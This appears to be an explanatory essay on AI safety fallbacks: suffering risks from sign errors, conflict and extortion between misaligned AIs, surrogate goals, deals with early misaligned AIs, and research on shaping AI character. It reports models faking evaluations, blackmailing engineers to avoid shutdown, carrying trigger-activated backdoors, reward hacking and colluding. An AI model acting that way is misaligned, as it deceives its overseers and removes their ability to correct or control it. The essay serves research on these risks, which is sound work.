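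Yudkowsky doubts that a decoy in the AI's goals would protect against a sign error for long. Developers could make the AI regard some harmless event, such as the appearance of a piece of paper with a certain code on it, as the worst thing that could happen. After a sign error, the AI would fill the universe with those pieces of paper. But he expects a capable AI to see that the event is a danger only because its own goals mention it, which would give it a reason to leave the decoy out of any successor it built. A decoy event that sometimes happened by itself might last longer, but he prefers a deeper solution.

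His solution is to never give an early AI a full description of human values. It would perform limited tasks and avoid any large effect that its operators had not approved. Where people had to label outcomes for it, they would give death and everything worse the same label, "bad". If someone then flipped the sign of its goal, the AI might still kill everyone, but it would lack the information needed to find something worse.

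Yudkowsky believes developers can keep an AI a long way from the very worst outcomes, because those are a much smaller target. That distance does not protect against ordinary catastrophe. He thinks any AI powerful enough to save the world is unavoidably close to one that would destroy it, so developers can only try to prevent the errors in between, much as engineers do with a calculator that might give −34 instead of 34.

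His proposal also fits badly with how developers now build AI. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which includes detailed accounts of what people fear most. Developers could still keep the worst outcomes out of a model's goals, since knowing what torture is does not give a model the goal of causing it. But Yudkowsky's limited AI would have to be ignorant of those outcomes, and developers cannot keep them out of a language model's knowledge. Sotala and Gloor suggest a different protection, a simple and unambitious fallback goal that takes over if the main one fails a safety test. This would require a working test that people with different values could agree on.

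### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that alignment work raises the chance of a good outcome from 5% to 10%, and the chance of an outcome worse than extinction from 1% to 3%. Let extinction count as 0, the good outcome as G and the worst outcome as −B. The expected value is then:

- without the work: 0.05G − 0.01B
- with the work: 0.10G − 0.03B

The work adds 0.05G and costs 0.02B, so it pays only if B is less than 2.5 times G. With G set to 1:

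| How bad the worst outcome is (B) | Value without the work | Value with the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 2.5 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 10 | −0.05 | −0.20 |

People can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about the work. Sotala and Gloor explain that classical utilitarians may think 10²⁰ miserable lives are exactly as bad as 10²⁰ happy lives are good. If the two outcomes had equal populations, these utilitarians would set B equal to G and support the work. Someone who believes no amount of happiness can make up for torture would oppose it, because it triples the chance of the worst outcome. Others think it matters to make existing people happy but not to create more happy people. For them G is much smaller, since nearly everyone in a good future would be someone new.

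The probabilities matter just as much. If the work raised the chance of the worst outcome only from 1% to 1.1%, it would be worth doing unless that outcome was more than 50 times as bad as the good outcome was good.

Counting extinction as zero also makes the work look worse than it may be. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) observes that futures without humans could differ enormously in how much suffering they contain. Suppose a takeover by an indifferent AI, with its suffering workers and simulations, is worth −E instead of 0. The work makes that less likely, cutting its chance from 94% to 87%, so the work now pays if

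B < 2.5G + 3.5E

Even someone who gave happiness no weight would then support it, as long as the worst outcome was less than 3.5 times as bad as an ordinary takeover.

Tomasik gives a more troubling calculation for people who mainly want to reduce suffering. He supposes that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible, and that a sign error in an AI designed to oppose suffering could produce the maximum. On these numbers, developers would do better not to give the AI that goal if the chance of such an error were above one in a million. People who want more paperclips have much less to fear from a sign error, because the universe has hardly any paperclips to lose. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and does not conclude that concern for suffering does harm, but he is less sure that developers should write it explicitly into an AI.

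### How likely such outcomes are

Sotala and Gloor argue that s-risks are reasonably probable but give no figure. *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* argues that an accidental suffering-maximiser is "vanishingly unlikely" because specifying a hell takes about as much precision as specifying a utopia. On this argument, developers with tools good enough to specify a hell could also specify a utopia, while developers with poor tools would produce an AI with more or less random goals that killed everyone quickly.

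This is a good argument against most ways of reaching the very worst outcome by accident. It is weaker against a sign error, because the developers would already have done the precise work and the bug would only reverse it. But a sign error could produce that outcome only if the developers had come close to success, so a severe pessimist should multiply the small chance of near success by the small chance of the bug.

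Less extreme outcomes need less precision. A good life depends on many things going right, and one serious failure can spoil it, so an AI could easily create minds that were roughly human and mostly miserable. The precision argument is also explicitly about technical capabilities, so it does not address the risk of a cruel person misusing a well-aligned AI. However, most people want the future to go well, and hardly anybody would work for a terrible one for its own sake.

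### Whether more alignment work increases the risk

Tomasik compares the risk of near misses to the Laffer curve, on which tax revenue is zero at rates of 0% and 100% and peaks somewhere in between. The risk is about zero with no alignment research, because nobody has aimed the AI at human values, and zero again with perfect research. It peaks somewhere in the middle, so whether more research raises or lowers the risk depends on which side of the peak we are on. The curve shows only this risk. The overall value of the future would dip before full alignment only if near misses were bad enough to outweigh the successes that become more common at the same time.

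A toy model illustrates where the peak might be. Suppose alignment has ten independent parts. An AI that gets all ten right is aligned, an AI that gets exactly one wrong is a near miss, and an AI that gets two or more wrong is effectively indifferent to humans.

| Chance of getting each part right | Aligned | Near miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 12.1% |
| 80% | 10.7% | 26.8% |
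| 90% | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| 95% | 59.9% | 31.5% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 9.1% |

A near miss is most likely when the chance of full success is about 35%. Pessimists put that chance well below 35%, so on this model more alignment work would raise the risk of a near miss, and their worry is justified. But most near misses would probably not be worse than extinction. If one in 20 were, raising the chance of getting each part right from 70% to 80% would add 7.9 percentage points to the chance of success and only about 0.7 to the chance of an outcome worse than extinction. The work would be worth doing unless that outcome was about 11 times as bad as success was good.

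The model treats alignment work as a single quantity, which is misleading. Research that helps people notice a mistake and correct or shut down an AI lets them try again, so near misses are less likely to last. Research that teaches an AI more about human values without making it easier to correct could do the opposite.

### What people who work on s-risks recommend

*The case against AI alignment* takes the worry furthest. It accepts that unaligned AI would probably cause human extinction, but questions on moral grounds whether people should develop alignment at all. A commenter asked whether this meant supporting the genocide of humanity, and suggested opposing any AI more advanced than today's instead. Alignment pessimists who want a halt already take that position, and a halt would avoid the trade-off between extinction and almost aligned AI for as long as it lasted.

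Sotala and Gloor also look for measures that avoid the trade-off, so people with different values can support them together. They recommend general alignment work, because most people's values oppose suffering and an aligned superintelligence could prevent s-risks unrelated to misaligned AI. They also recommend fallback goals, designs of the kind Yudkowsky describes, and research into what makes a system able to suffer. Tomasik thinks people worried about near misses can probably achieve more by studying how to avoid them than by trying to change the total amount of alignment research.

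The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) now calls its 2020 list of priorities outdated. Most of its current work is on preventing destructive bargaining between AIs and on how language models acquire malicious personalities, which its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes as "especially concerning from an s-risk perspective". CLR is also studying how its own proposals might make things worse, and which developments would show that they are safe to put into practice.

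## Steering AI away from spite, extortion and destructive conflict

A misaligned AI that escapes human control may have equally powerful rivals. Several developers might lose control of their AIs at about the same time, human states might still have enough weapons to resist, and an AI that spread into space might eventually meet alien civilisations. A war between such powers could destroy much of what they were fighting over. One side might threaten to create suffering on a vast scale because the other cares about preventing it. CLR, the s-risk research group, therefore studies how a misaligned AI would treat such rivals, and whether developers could improve that behaviour without solving alignment.

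A war between two misaligned AIs could be a loss for us too, because one of them may share some human values. Lukas Finnveden of Forethought also points to a period in which AIs have escaped and could plausibly seize control, but humanity still has a chance of winning. A settlement at that point could leave both sides better off than a war.

### Why capable agents might still fight

Some people expect superintelligences never to fight each other, because intelligent agents should be able to find a settlement that both sides prefer to war. Suppose two AIs dispute resources worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 by fighting, whoever won. Each can then expect 30 on average from war, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than 30.

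*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, 2022) builds on the political scientist James Fearon's work on wars between states to explain why AGIs might fight and how they could avoid it. One cause of conflict is private information. If an AI thinks its rival is probably weak, its best strategy may be to offer very little and accept some risk that the rival is strong and will fight. The rival could make peace easier by revealing its strength, but that might also expose a weakness or a secret weapon. Clifton suggests that one side could reveal its strength and secrets after the other has committed not to exploit them. If the evidence shows that it would win a war 70% of the time, the two sides hold a lottery that it has a 70% chance of winning, instead of fighting.

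The lottery works only if the loser keeps its promise, and wars can also start because countries cannot make binding promises. A country that expects its neighbour to become much stronger may attack now, even if both would prefer a treaty, because the neighbour cannot prove that it will honour the treaty once it is strong.

Agents that can bind themselves may still make demands that clash. Suppose each AI can either lock in a demand for 60 of the 100 or settle for 40, and a clash leaves both with nothing. Locking in 60 yields more on average if the chance that the rival does the same is below one in three. If both AIs put that chance at 20%, both lock in 60 and both get nothing. Each made a reasonable choice given what it believed, but at least one of those beliefs was badly wrong. Either AI could instead promise to back down if the demands clashed, but a rival that knew this would demand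 more.

AIs might be much better than humans at avoiding some of these problems. They could let a rival inspect copies of themselves, or jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Clifton gives three reasons why this might not be enough:

- An AI in a close race may not have time to redesign itself to be more transparent.
- Early AIs may be able to start a destructive war before they are able to inspect one another or build successors.
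- The behaviour of a very complex civilisation may be impossible to summarise, so a rival could learn how willing it was to fight only by running expensive simulations of it.

Inspection helps only if the copy being inspected is genuine, and a rival would have good reason to doubt that. Better inspection also wouldn't stop two AIs from locking in incompatible demands before either had seen what the other had done.

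Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (2022) gives two conditions for technical work now to help. AIs must be likely to fight some avoidable wars, and solving alignment must be either not enough to prevent those wars or not necessary for reducing them. Alignment might not be enough if an AI that sincerely served its overseers locked in a bad commitment before it could consult them. It might not be necessary if developers can remove a simple trait such as spite from an AI whose other goals they cannot control. The second possibility matters more to a severe pessimist.

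### Spite

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), call an agent spiteful if, at least in some conditions, it wants to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake. A simple formula captures the idea. If A and B receive payoffs x and y, a spiteful A acts to maximise

x − λy

where λ, a number above zero, measures how much A values B's losses. An agent that ignores others has a λ of zero. A vengeful agent has a positive λ only towards those it thinks have wronged it, and a bigoted one only towards members of some group. An agent that punishes purely to deter future attacks is not spiteful, although it may look the same from outside.

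In the dispute over 100, a share of s is worth s − λ(100 − s) to an AI that makes peace, and war is worth 30 − 30λ. If both AIs are equally spiteful, the room for a deal shrinks quickly:

| λ | Smallest share each will accept | Width of the range of acceptable splits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30 | 40 |
| 0.25 | 38 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 13.3 |
| 1 | 50 | 0 |

When λ is 1, each AI's pleasure in its rival's losses exactly cancels its own losses, so war does it no net harm by its own standards. Such extreme spite is probably rare, but even moderate spite makes the other causes of war more dangerous. It narrows the range of offers that both sides prefer to war, so a small misjudgement can push an offer outside that range.

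Training can reward spite directly. Developers who score an AI by how far it beats its opponent are rewarding it for x − y, which is the same as setting λ to 1. An AI that could either gain one point or destroy three of its opponent's would learn to destroy the three. Zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, reward spite in the same way, as does any process that keeps only the best performer in a group.

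Spite can also be useful to the agent that has it. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver known to enjoy crashes will usually win, because everyone else swerves. Macé and colleagues also worry that an AI may learn spite by imitating people who retaliate even when retaliation does them no good, or may learn to threaten terrible punishments that all its training partners avoid provoking. Training would then never correct the punishing behavior, because the AI would never have to carry it out.

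Their countermeasures follow from these causes:

- Score AIs on their own results instead of their rank.
- Give them some reward for helping others.
- Replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills.
- Remove pointless retaliation from the examples they imitate.
- Search for situations that provoke spite, and penalise it there.

Most of these measures look easy to adopt, although some alignment methods, such as debate between AIs, depend on competition. It is harder to tell a spiteful AI from one that punishes for good reasons, and the distinction matters because an AI that never punished anyone would be easy to exploit. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Measurement Research Agenda* proposes measuring how readily models make large threats, escalate conflicts and recommend harsh punishments, but these tendencies could have causes other than spite.

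Macé and colleagues concentrate on preferences because agents usually try to preserve what they want, so an early influence might last even if alignment failed. They are not confident that it would, and nobody yet knows whether traits from early training survive, a problem for every attempt to shape a misaligned AI. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an AI with broadly human abilities might also change its own goals to become better at promising, threatening and resisting blackmail. If so, an AI trained not to be spiteful might decide that some spite would help it win disputes.

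### Extortion

An extortionist threatens to do something it would otherwise have no reason to do, so that its target will pay to prevent it. In this example, the threatener demands 30, and all payoffs are relative to a world in which it never made the threat:

| What happens | Target | Threatener |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The target pays | −30 | +30 |
| The target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat | −100 | −10 |
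| The target refuses and the threatener backs down | 0 | 0 |

If the threatener always carries out its threats and the target pays with probability p, the threatener gains 30p − 10(1 − p) on average, so threats are profitable when the target pays more than 25% of the time. Nobody would have a reason to threaten a target that never paid, as long as every potential threatener believed that it never would. But a threatener might think the target was bluffing, or might have committed to the threat before learning of the target's policy.

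Carrying out a threat that has already failed brings no immediate gain, so threats work best for agents that can bind themselves in advance or have a reputation to protect. AIs that became better at making binding promises would probably also become better at extortion. Extortionists threaten what their victims value, so the danger is greatest when the victim is an AI that cares about suffering rather than, say, only about paperclips. The −100 in the table could then stand for billions of minds created and tormented only because the AI wanted to prevent their suffering.

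### Surrogate goals

In 2018 Tobias Baumann, a researcher on s-risks, proposed surrogate goals as a way to make threats harmless. The target builds an AI that also cares about something meaningless, and lets it handle all negotiations. In Clifton's example, the AI dislikes computer simulations of clouds so much that it gives in to a threat to create them exactly as often as it would have given in to the original threat. A threatener then has no reason to prefer the harmful threat. If it threatens to simulate clouds and negotiations fail, carrying out the threat harms nobody.

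Suppose the target in the example above pays 40% of the time, and carrying out the cloud threat costs the threatener 9 instead of 10. The average results are:

| Kind of threat | Target | Threatener |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Against what the target really values | −72 | +6 |
| Against the surrogate goal | −12 | +6.6 |

The method removes the catastrophe that follows when extortion fails, but it does not prevent extortion, because the target still loses the 30 whenever it pays.

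The threatener will threaten clouds instead only if it is nearly as likely to be paid and can check that the AI really has the surrogate goal, since any target could falsely claim to have one. In the example, it would go back to the original threat if it expected the AI to pay less than about 38.5% of the time when it threatened clouds. If simulating the clouds costs slightly less than carrying out the original threat, that helps to compensate the threatener for any remaining doubt. But a much lower cost would be a mistake. If simulating the clouds cost only 1, threats would be profitable against a target that paid just over 3% of the time, so more agents would make them.

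The AI that negotiates must also actually dislike the clouds. A human who kept control of the negotiations would know that the clouds were harmless and refuse to give in, and a threatener who expected this would return to the original threat. For the same reason, it may matter that the AI acquires its surrogate goal before anyone decides how hard to bargain, so that whoever decides wants to avoid the clouds.

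### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement, which Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer defined in a 2021 paper. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A safe one does this whatever strategies the parties started with. If p stands for the strategies they would have used, and f(p) for the modified versions, then every party i must receive at least as much as before:

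uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ uᵢ(p) for every possible p

Oesterheld and Conitzer considered people who send representatives to negotiate and cannot predict how those representatives will behave. They showed that such people can sometimes change the instructions they give so that everyone gains, without estimating the chances of each outcome.

Two AIs could also agree that, if talks failed, they would simulate a war and accept the result instead of fighting one. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), suggests single combat as a rough historical precedent. He considers such measures unusually robust because the parties need not agree on what is fair, which AIs with very different values might be unable to do. Each side makes the demands it would have made anyway, so neither becomes easier to exploit, and the agreement changes only how much harm a failed negotiation does.

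### Whether self-interested agents would agree

Everyone gains if everyone adopts the same improvement, but each agent might still do better by refusing. Just as people may drive faster in safer cars, an AI that knew a failed negotiation would lead only to simulated clouds might demand more, and its rivals, expecting this, might not take part. A rival might also refuse the improvement and bargain more aggressively against anyone who had adopted it. Or the two might insist on different improvements, which would recreate the original dispute.

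Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé showed in a 2024 paper that rational agents would avoid all three problems under certain assumptions. Their agents submit programs that can read each other, and each program keeps its original demand but offers a fallback if the demands clash. DiGiovanni gives an example in which two AIs are deciding how much weight a successor should give to each one's values. A demands 50%, while B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Each could add a clause saying that, if the demands clash and the other side has a similar clause, it will attempt a takeover without the doomsday device. Neither has to change its demand, and both prefer an ordinary struggle to destruction.

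The fallback in the 2024 result leaves no agent worse off than if it had conceded completely. In this example, A would get at least 20% and B at least 50%. But the fallback should not give A much more than 20%, or A could gain by holding out. Up to 30% of the value might therefore go to neither side, which is wasteful but far better than doomsday.

The assumptions are demanding. The agents must commit at the same time, although DiGiovanni says unpublished work suggests the main argument may not depend on this. They must be able to verify how a rival's program would have responded to other programs, not only what it did. They must also believe that a rival who refuses the fallback will not bargain harder for that reason. DiGiovanni defends this last assumption by pointing out that an agent can deny the fallback to anyone who does bargain harder. But he concedes that rivals may judge each other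 by crude signs, such as whether they use these measures at all, and treat those that do as easy targets.

A subtler problem arises when an AI's demands depend on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose an AI demands 60% whether or not its rival agrees to a harmless fallback in place of war, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the rival would refuse. The rival loses nothing by agreeing, since the demand is the same either way. But the prospect of the fallback has still raised the AI's demand, which makes a real war more likely if the rival refuses. Researchers disagree about whether agents need to rule this out.

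### Deals between humans and early misaligned AIs

Humans may also have to bargain with AIs. In 2025 several AI safety researchers proposed offering deals to misaligned AIs that are useful but not yet strong enough to have a good chance of taking over. Such an AI might have poor alternatives to a deal. If it does nothing, its developer may soon replace it with a model that has different goals, and if it rebels, it will probably fail.

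The AI could offer to reveal its real goals, work honestly on alignment research, point out flaws in its monitoring, or report other AIs that are plotting. Humans could offer to preserve its weights, set aside money for purposes it chooses, or promise it a share of the resources that a safely managed future would produce. This trade would happen while humans still had a lot to offer, unlike a trade for survival after a takeover.

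Let w be the AI's chance of a successful takeover, r the share of future resources that humans offer, and h the chance it gives to their keeping the promise. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, and gets nothing without a deal unless it takes over, it should accept when

h × r > w

An AI with a 1% chance of taking over should accept a promise of 5% of the future if it thinks the promise is 50% likely to be kept, because the offer is then worth 2.5% to it. At 10% trust, the offer is worth only 0.5%, and the AI should refuse. If a later model had a 20% chance of taking over, humans would have to offer more than 40% of the future even at 50% trust. Humans can therefore offer much less if they make deals early, and doubling an AI's trust raises the value of an offer as much as doubling the share promised. An AI with the diminishing returns to resources that Finnveden hopes for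 would accept far less.

Earning that trust would be difficult. An AI cannot take its developer to court, and the developer controls almost everything the AI sees. Developers also routinely test models with invented situations, so a model has good reason to suspect that an offer is another test. A company could publish its policy, reserve a specific phrase for sincere offers, keep small promises now, and give an independent trustee money that the company cannot take back. These steps would not guarantee that a future government would keep a promise to give a defeated AI part of the universe.

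Humans would also have to trust the AI. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the standard causes of war to this relationship and finds that failures of information and commitment are especially likely. AI capabilities and intentions are hard to assess, and humans and AIs may interpret the same evidence differently. Those capabilities are also growing, so an AI that honestly accepts a deal when its chance of victory is 1% may regret it when the chance reaches 30%. Most of this problem can be avoided if the AI fulfils its side of the deal immediately, such as by proving its own misalignment or exposing a flaw that engineers can check, instead of promising not to rebel next year.

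Payments might create bad incentives too. If developers paid every model that confessed to hidden goals, an aligned model might learn to make some up. Rewarding an AI because it could cause harm would also start to resemble giving in to extortion. Developers could reduce these risks by paying for verified help and never paying an AI to call off a threat.

### Whether capable AIs would solve this themselves

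CLR largely accepts that anyone capable of waging a war between superintelligences could presumably think of surrogate goals, and it expects AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default. It argues for working on these improvements now because AIs or humans might make commitments that rule them out before anyone uses them.

For example, cautious developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. This is a sensible rule against misalignment, but if a war killed the humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any human. Many pessimists would hesitate to add any exception to such a rule, since a misaligned AI could misuse it.

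Early AIs may also be bad at this kind of reasoning. In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) reported that current models were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material, though it based this on its own experience, not a systematic test. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to test whether models endorse rash commitments. CLR acknowledges that results from today's models may be weak evidence about later ones. According to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), CLR has posted a brief report on its first tests and is building a benchmark, but a severe shortage of people limits progress.

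The objection therefore seems mostly right about mature superintelligences but weaker for earlier AIs. The value of work now depends on how often those earlier AIs will be able to make irreversible commitments but lack the judgement to avoid bad ones, and nobody has a good estimate of that. One reader of the 2026 agenda asked for a list of concrete scenarios in which the measures would help, which would make the question easier to judge.

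### Whether work now could backfire

If agents could commit and disclose perfectly, several causes of war might disappear, but Clifton warns that a partial improvement in these abilities could make things worse by encouraging agents to make threats they would previously have considered unconvincing. An agent that sees others becoming better able to commit may also rush to commit first, before it has thought carefully about what to demand.

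Removing spite carries a different risk. If an AI shares some human values and its rivals learn that it is not spiteful, they may offer it worse deals. Macé and colleagues think this effect is small, partly because rivals may not know how spiteful the AI is or may have already chosen their strategies. They consider reducing spite only moderately more likely to help than to harm. The risk matters less to a severe pessimist, who expects the AI to be misaligned anyway.

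Better cooperation between AIs could also hurt humans directly. Teaching AIs to make binding agreements could make it easier for them to collude, as the Hugging Face agents did. Removing spite seems much less likely to help AIs collude, since it makes them less eager to harm others but doesn't teach them new ways to organise.

CLR tries to limit these dangers by focusing on clear mistakes, such as making an irreversible commitment without considering alternatives, and avoiding broad changes to how models bargain. Even this could backfire if it made AIs so reluctant to commit that they delayed useful commitments too. For example, a surrogate goal might not help an AI that adopts it after its rivals have settled on their threats.

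## Whether developers can shape an AI's character when they cannot align it

Under several fallbacks, developers would try to make a misaligned AI less spiteful, more cooperative or slightly fond of humans. These fallbacks all depend on developers being able to influence the character of an AI they cannot align. Researchers have given reasons to think that people could make an AI kinder without being able to make it safe, although the first ability might seem to imply the second. Since 2025 they have also run some relevant experiments, but only on models far weaker than a superintelligence.

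### Why some traits might be easier to train than obedience

In his Forethought essay, Finnveden suggests that training might almost never produce an obedient AI, since an AI with almost any other goal has a reason to resist correction. But an AI can lack spite, or want humans to do well by their own standards, while pursuing many other goals. Finnveden thinks some training methods might often produce these traits, so developers could find such a method without knowing how to align an AI.

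He is wary of the obvious approach, which is to train the AI on examples of the behaviour developers want. Developers can show it only situations they can create, and the result may be a shallow fix that works only in those. He thinks a trait is more likely to go beyond such a fix if it appears after a change to the model's design or its original training data. This method works only for traits that developers can find without much searching, which rules out human values as a whole.

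In *Plan B*, a talk he gave while working at CLR, Stastny (2025) offered further reasons to think developers might be able to shape the character of an AI they cannot align. An AI might behave well in training only because it hopes to gain power later. Many different long-term goals would make it behave equally well, so training does little to determine which one it has. Developers might therefore turn an AI that wants paperclips and the suffering of its rivals into one that wants only paperclips. The AI might also use some of the same habits of thought to pursue its real aims and to pretend, so training that changes its visible behaviour could change its hidden behaviour too.

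These arguments are speculative, as Stastny admitted. If training barely favors one goal over another, later training could also undo the improvement by accident.

### Choosing the best of several models

Finnveden also describes a last resort that requires much less understanding. Developers would train several models under somewhat different conditions, test them for spite and other traits, and deploy the one that did best. He calls this a "hail-mary effort" with a large chance of failing, because the models might recognise what the developers were testing for and fake good results.

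An invented example shows how much damage faking does. Suppose that 30% of training runs produce an AI without spite, and that developers train five models and choose at random among those that get the top score:

| What the spiteful models do in the test | Chance that the deployed model lacks spite |
| --- | --- |
| None of them fakes | 83% |
| Each has a 50% chance of faking successfully | 46% |
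| All of them fake successfully | 30% |
| All of them fake, and score slightly higher than sincere models | 0.2% |

In the last row, developers end up with a good model only if all five are good. This case is plausible, because a model that recognises the test may also know which answers the testers want. The first row is probably too optimistic even if no model fakes its answers, since one company's models share much of their training data and are likely to share faults.

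### How narrow training changes a whole character

The most surprising evidence that character is easy to change comes from an experiment in which models trained to write insecure code also became malicious in other ways. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without warning the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Researchers call this "emergent misalignment".

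According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the model was trained on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational. So when the model was trained on insecure code without that framing, it seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would write such code, as well as how to write it.

Other researchers have reproduced the effect. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the insecure-code training on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alignment fell in all four, based on 30 answers to each of Betley's eight questions. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists similar results from training on reward hacks and on bad medical advice. It also describes a case in which training on harmless data (outdated bird names) shifted the identity a model seemed to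 adopt.

One explanation is that a model learns many characters, or "personas", from human writing, and can fit new data more easily by switching personas than by learning one narrow exception. Some experiments have found features inside models that correspond to personas and cause the broad change. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* therefore treats personas as an especially promising way to steer how models behave outside their training.

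This partly supports Finnveden's premise, because a few thousand examples changed traits that nobody had trained directly. But it is easier to spoil a character by accident than to improve one on purpose. Critics also point out that real training mixes many kinds of data, so experiments on narrow data may exaggerate the effect.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow task and found no strong run that learned the task equally well and kept a better character. However, they could predict how aligned the model's answers would be after the narrow training from its internal activity on the test questions beforehand. Developers may therefore have more influence over a model's character earlier in training.

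### Training on principles

Anthropic researchers tried to use that influence deliberately in two experiments in May 2026. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents about the principles the models were supposed to follow. They did this after pretraining, which teaches a model to predict text, and before the usual alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could then end up with different values, depending on which principles the documents described.

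This is good evidence for the premise, because it shows that earlier training can determine what a model learns from later training. It is also concerning, since if the same examples of good behaviour are compatible with different values, developers cannot tell from those examples which values a model has learned.

In fictional dilemmas, AI models from across the industry have sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on examples of good behaviour was often not enough to fix this. Training the model to explain why some actions are better than others worked better, as did training it on documents about its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AIs. Together, the documents and stories cut misbehaviour in such dilemmas by more than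 a factor of three, although they did not resemble the tests.

Both teams were trying to align their models and had full control over the training. Their results show that a trait can spread to new situations when training goes fairly well, but they are weaker evidence about what happens to that trait in a model that turns out misaligned anyway.

Another experiment tested risk aversion, a trait that could be useful in that case. An AI that strongly preferred a safe, modest reward to a gamble might accept a deal with humans instead of attempting a takeover. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) cites work on this trait by Kristina Zhang, Elliott Thornley and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on gambles with prizes of up to $100, since nobody could safely train an AI with the fate of the world at stake. They then gave it hypothetical choices between cooperating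 for a likely payment and rebelling for a small chance of resources far larger than today's world economy.

Before training, the model cooperated about 2% of the time. The best methods raised this to 70%, and two others reached 52% and 39%. Models with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters gave similar results. This is a large change for such cheap training, but a 30% failure rate is far too high. If each choice were independent, a model facing ten choices would have only a 3% chance of never rebelling. The model was also answering written puzzles and could not actually rebel.

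### Changing a model that stays misaligned

Stastny's experiment is the closest to a direct test of the premise, because he deliberately left part of the model misaligned. Its design has two stages:

1. He trained models to refuse dangerous requests, such as how to build a bomb, unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. With the trigger, they helped.
2. He gave them safety training without using the trigger, as if the developers did not know it existed. The models learned to prefer refusing, but also to prefer a useless answer to a useful one whenever they did comply.

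He then used the trigger again. After the first stage, an AI judge had scored the models' answers at about 7.5 out of 10 for how much they would help someone do harm. Safety training that taught only refusal barely changed this score. Adding the preference for useless answers made the most harmful answers much rarer in all three models, which ranged from 8 billion to about 32 billion parameters. Some harmful answers remained, and the models became slightly less likely to refuse in general.

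Greenblatt suggested a control in which models learned to refuse partly in German, to check whether any surprising training data would disrupt the hidden behaviour. The German refusals did disrupt it somewhat, but Stastny's method still worked better once he used more natural refusals. *Training with Honeypots*, a 2026 conference paper, supports the general idea. It reports that successful attacks on models became rarer and less harmful when safety training included decoy answers.

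These results may not be about misaligned goals. A model with a backdoor has learned a rule for when to misbehave, and it may not care how harmful its answers are. Stastny thought this indifference might be why the method worked. He expected that if developers kept restoring the backdoor, the model would gradually learn to resist the change. An AI that actually wanted to hurt its rivals might resist too. He suggested testing whether the method could make an AI less spiteful, but had no plans to run the test himself.

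Reinforcement learning sometimes rewards cheating, and a model that learns to cheat may also learn to seek power. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes another approach to this problem, which is to give the model a harmless motive for cheating in advance, a wish to score well on its current task. People using the finished model would tell it that it will get full marks whatever it does, so the wish should no longer affect its behaviour. Redwood published the idea while still running its first tests, and warned that it might make models cheat more or crowd out good motives.

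### Measuring spite and cooperation

Direct measurements of spite are hard to find, but economists have long used games that measure something close to it. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects. A rejection leaves both with nothing, so people who reject low offers give up money to hurt someone who treated them badly. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compared four families of models with human players. GPT, Qwen and Llama models accepted lower offers than people did. GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models also gave away more than people in the dictator game, where one player decides how to divide the money.

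These models were therefore, if anything, less vengeful than people. But the games are famous, so a model may be repeating what it has read about how a decent person plays. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) tested models on three cooperation games and three punishment games, and found that those that reason at length before answering tend to cooperate less and punish less. If that trend continued, more capable models would be more selfish but not more spiteful.

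An AI could still learn something worse from human ideas of justice. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* mentions that GPT-4 once recommended 6.3 billion years of solitary confinement for a resurrected Hitler. The essay acknowledges that this example was chosen because it was striking, and suggests a proper experiment that would show models punishments most people consider fair and test whether they start recommending extreme ones.

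The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has described other experiments, such as training a model to act spitefully in simple games and checking whether it becomes spiteful elsewhere. Finnveden proposes comparing models trained only on zero-sum games with models also trained on cooperative games. CLR stresses in its agenda that nobody can simulate a conflict between powerful AIs well enough to check whether such tests predict how a real one would go.

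### Whether the traits last

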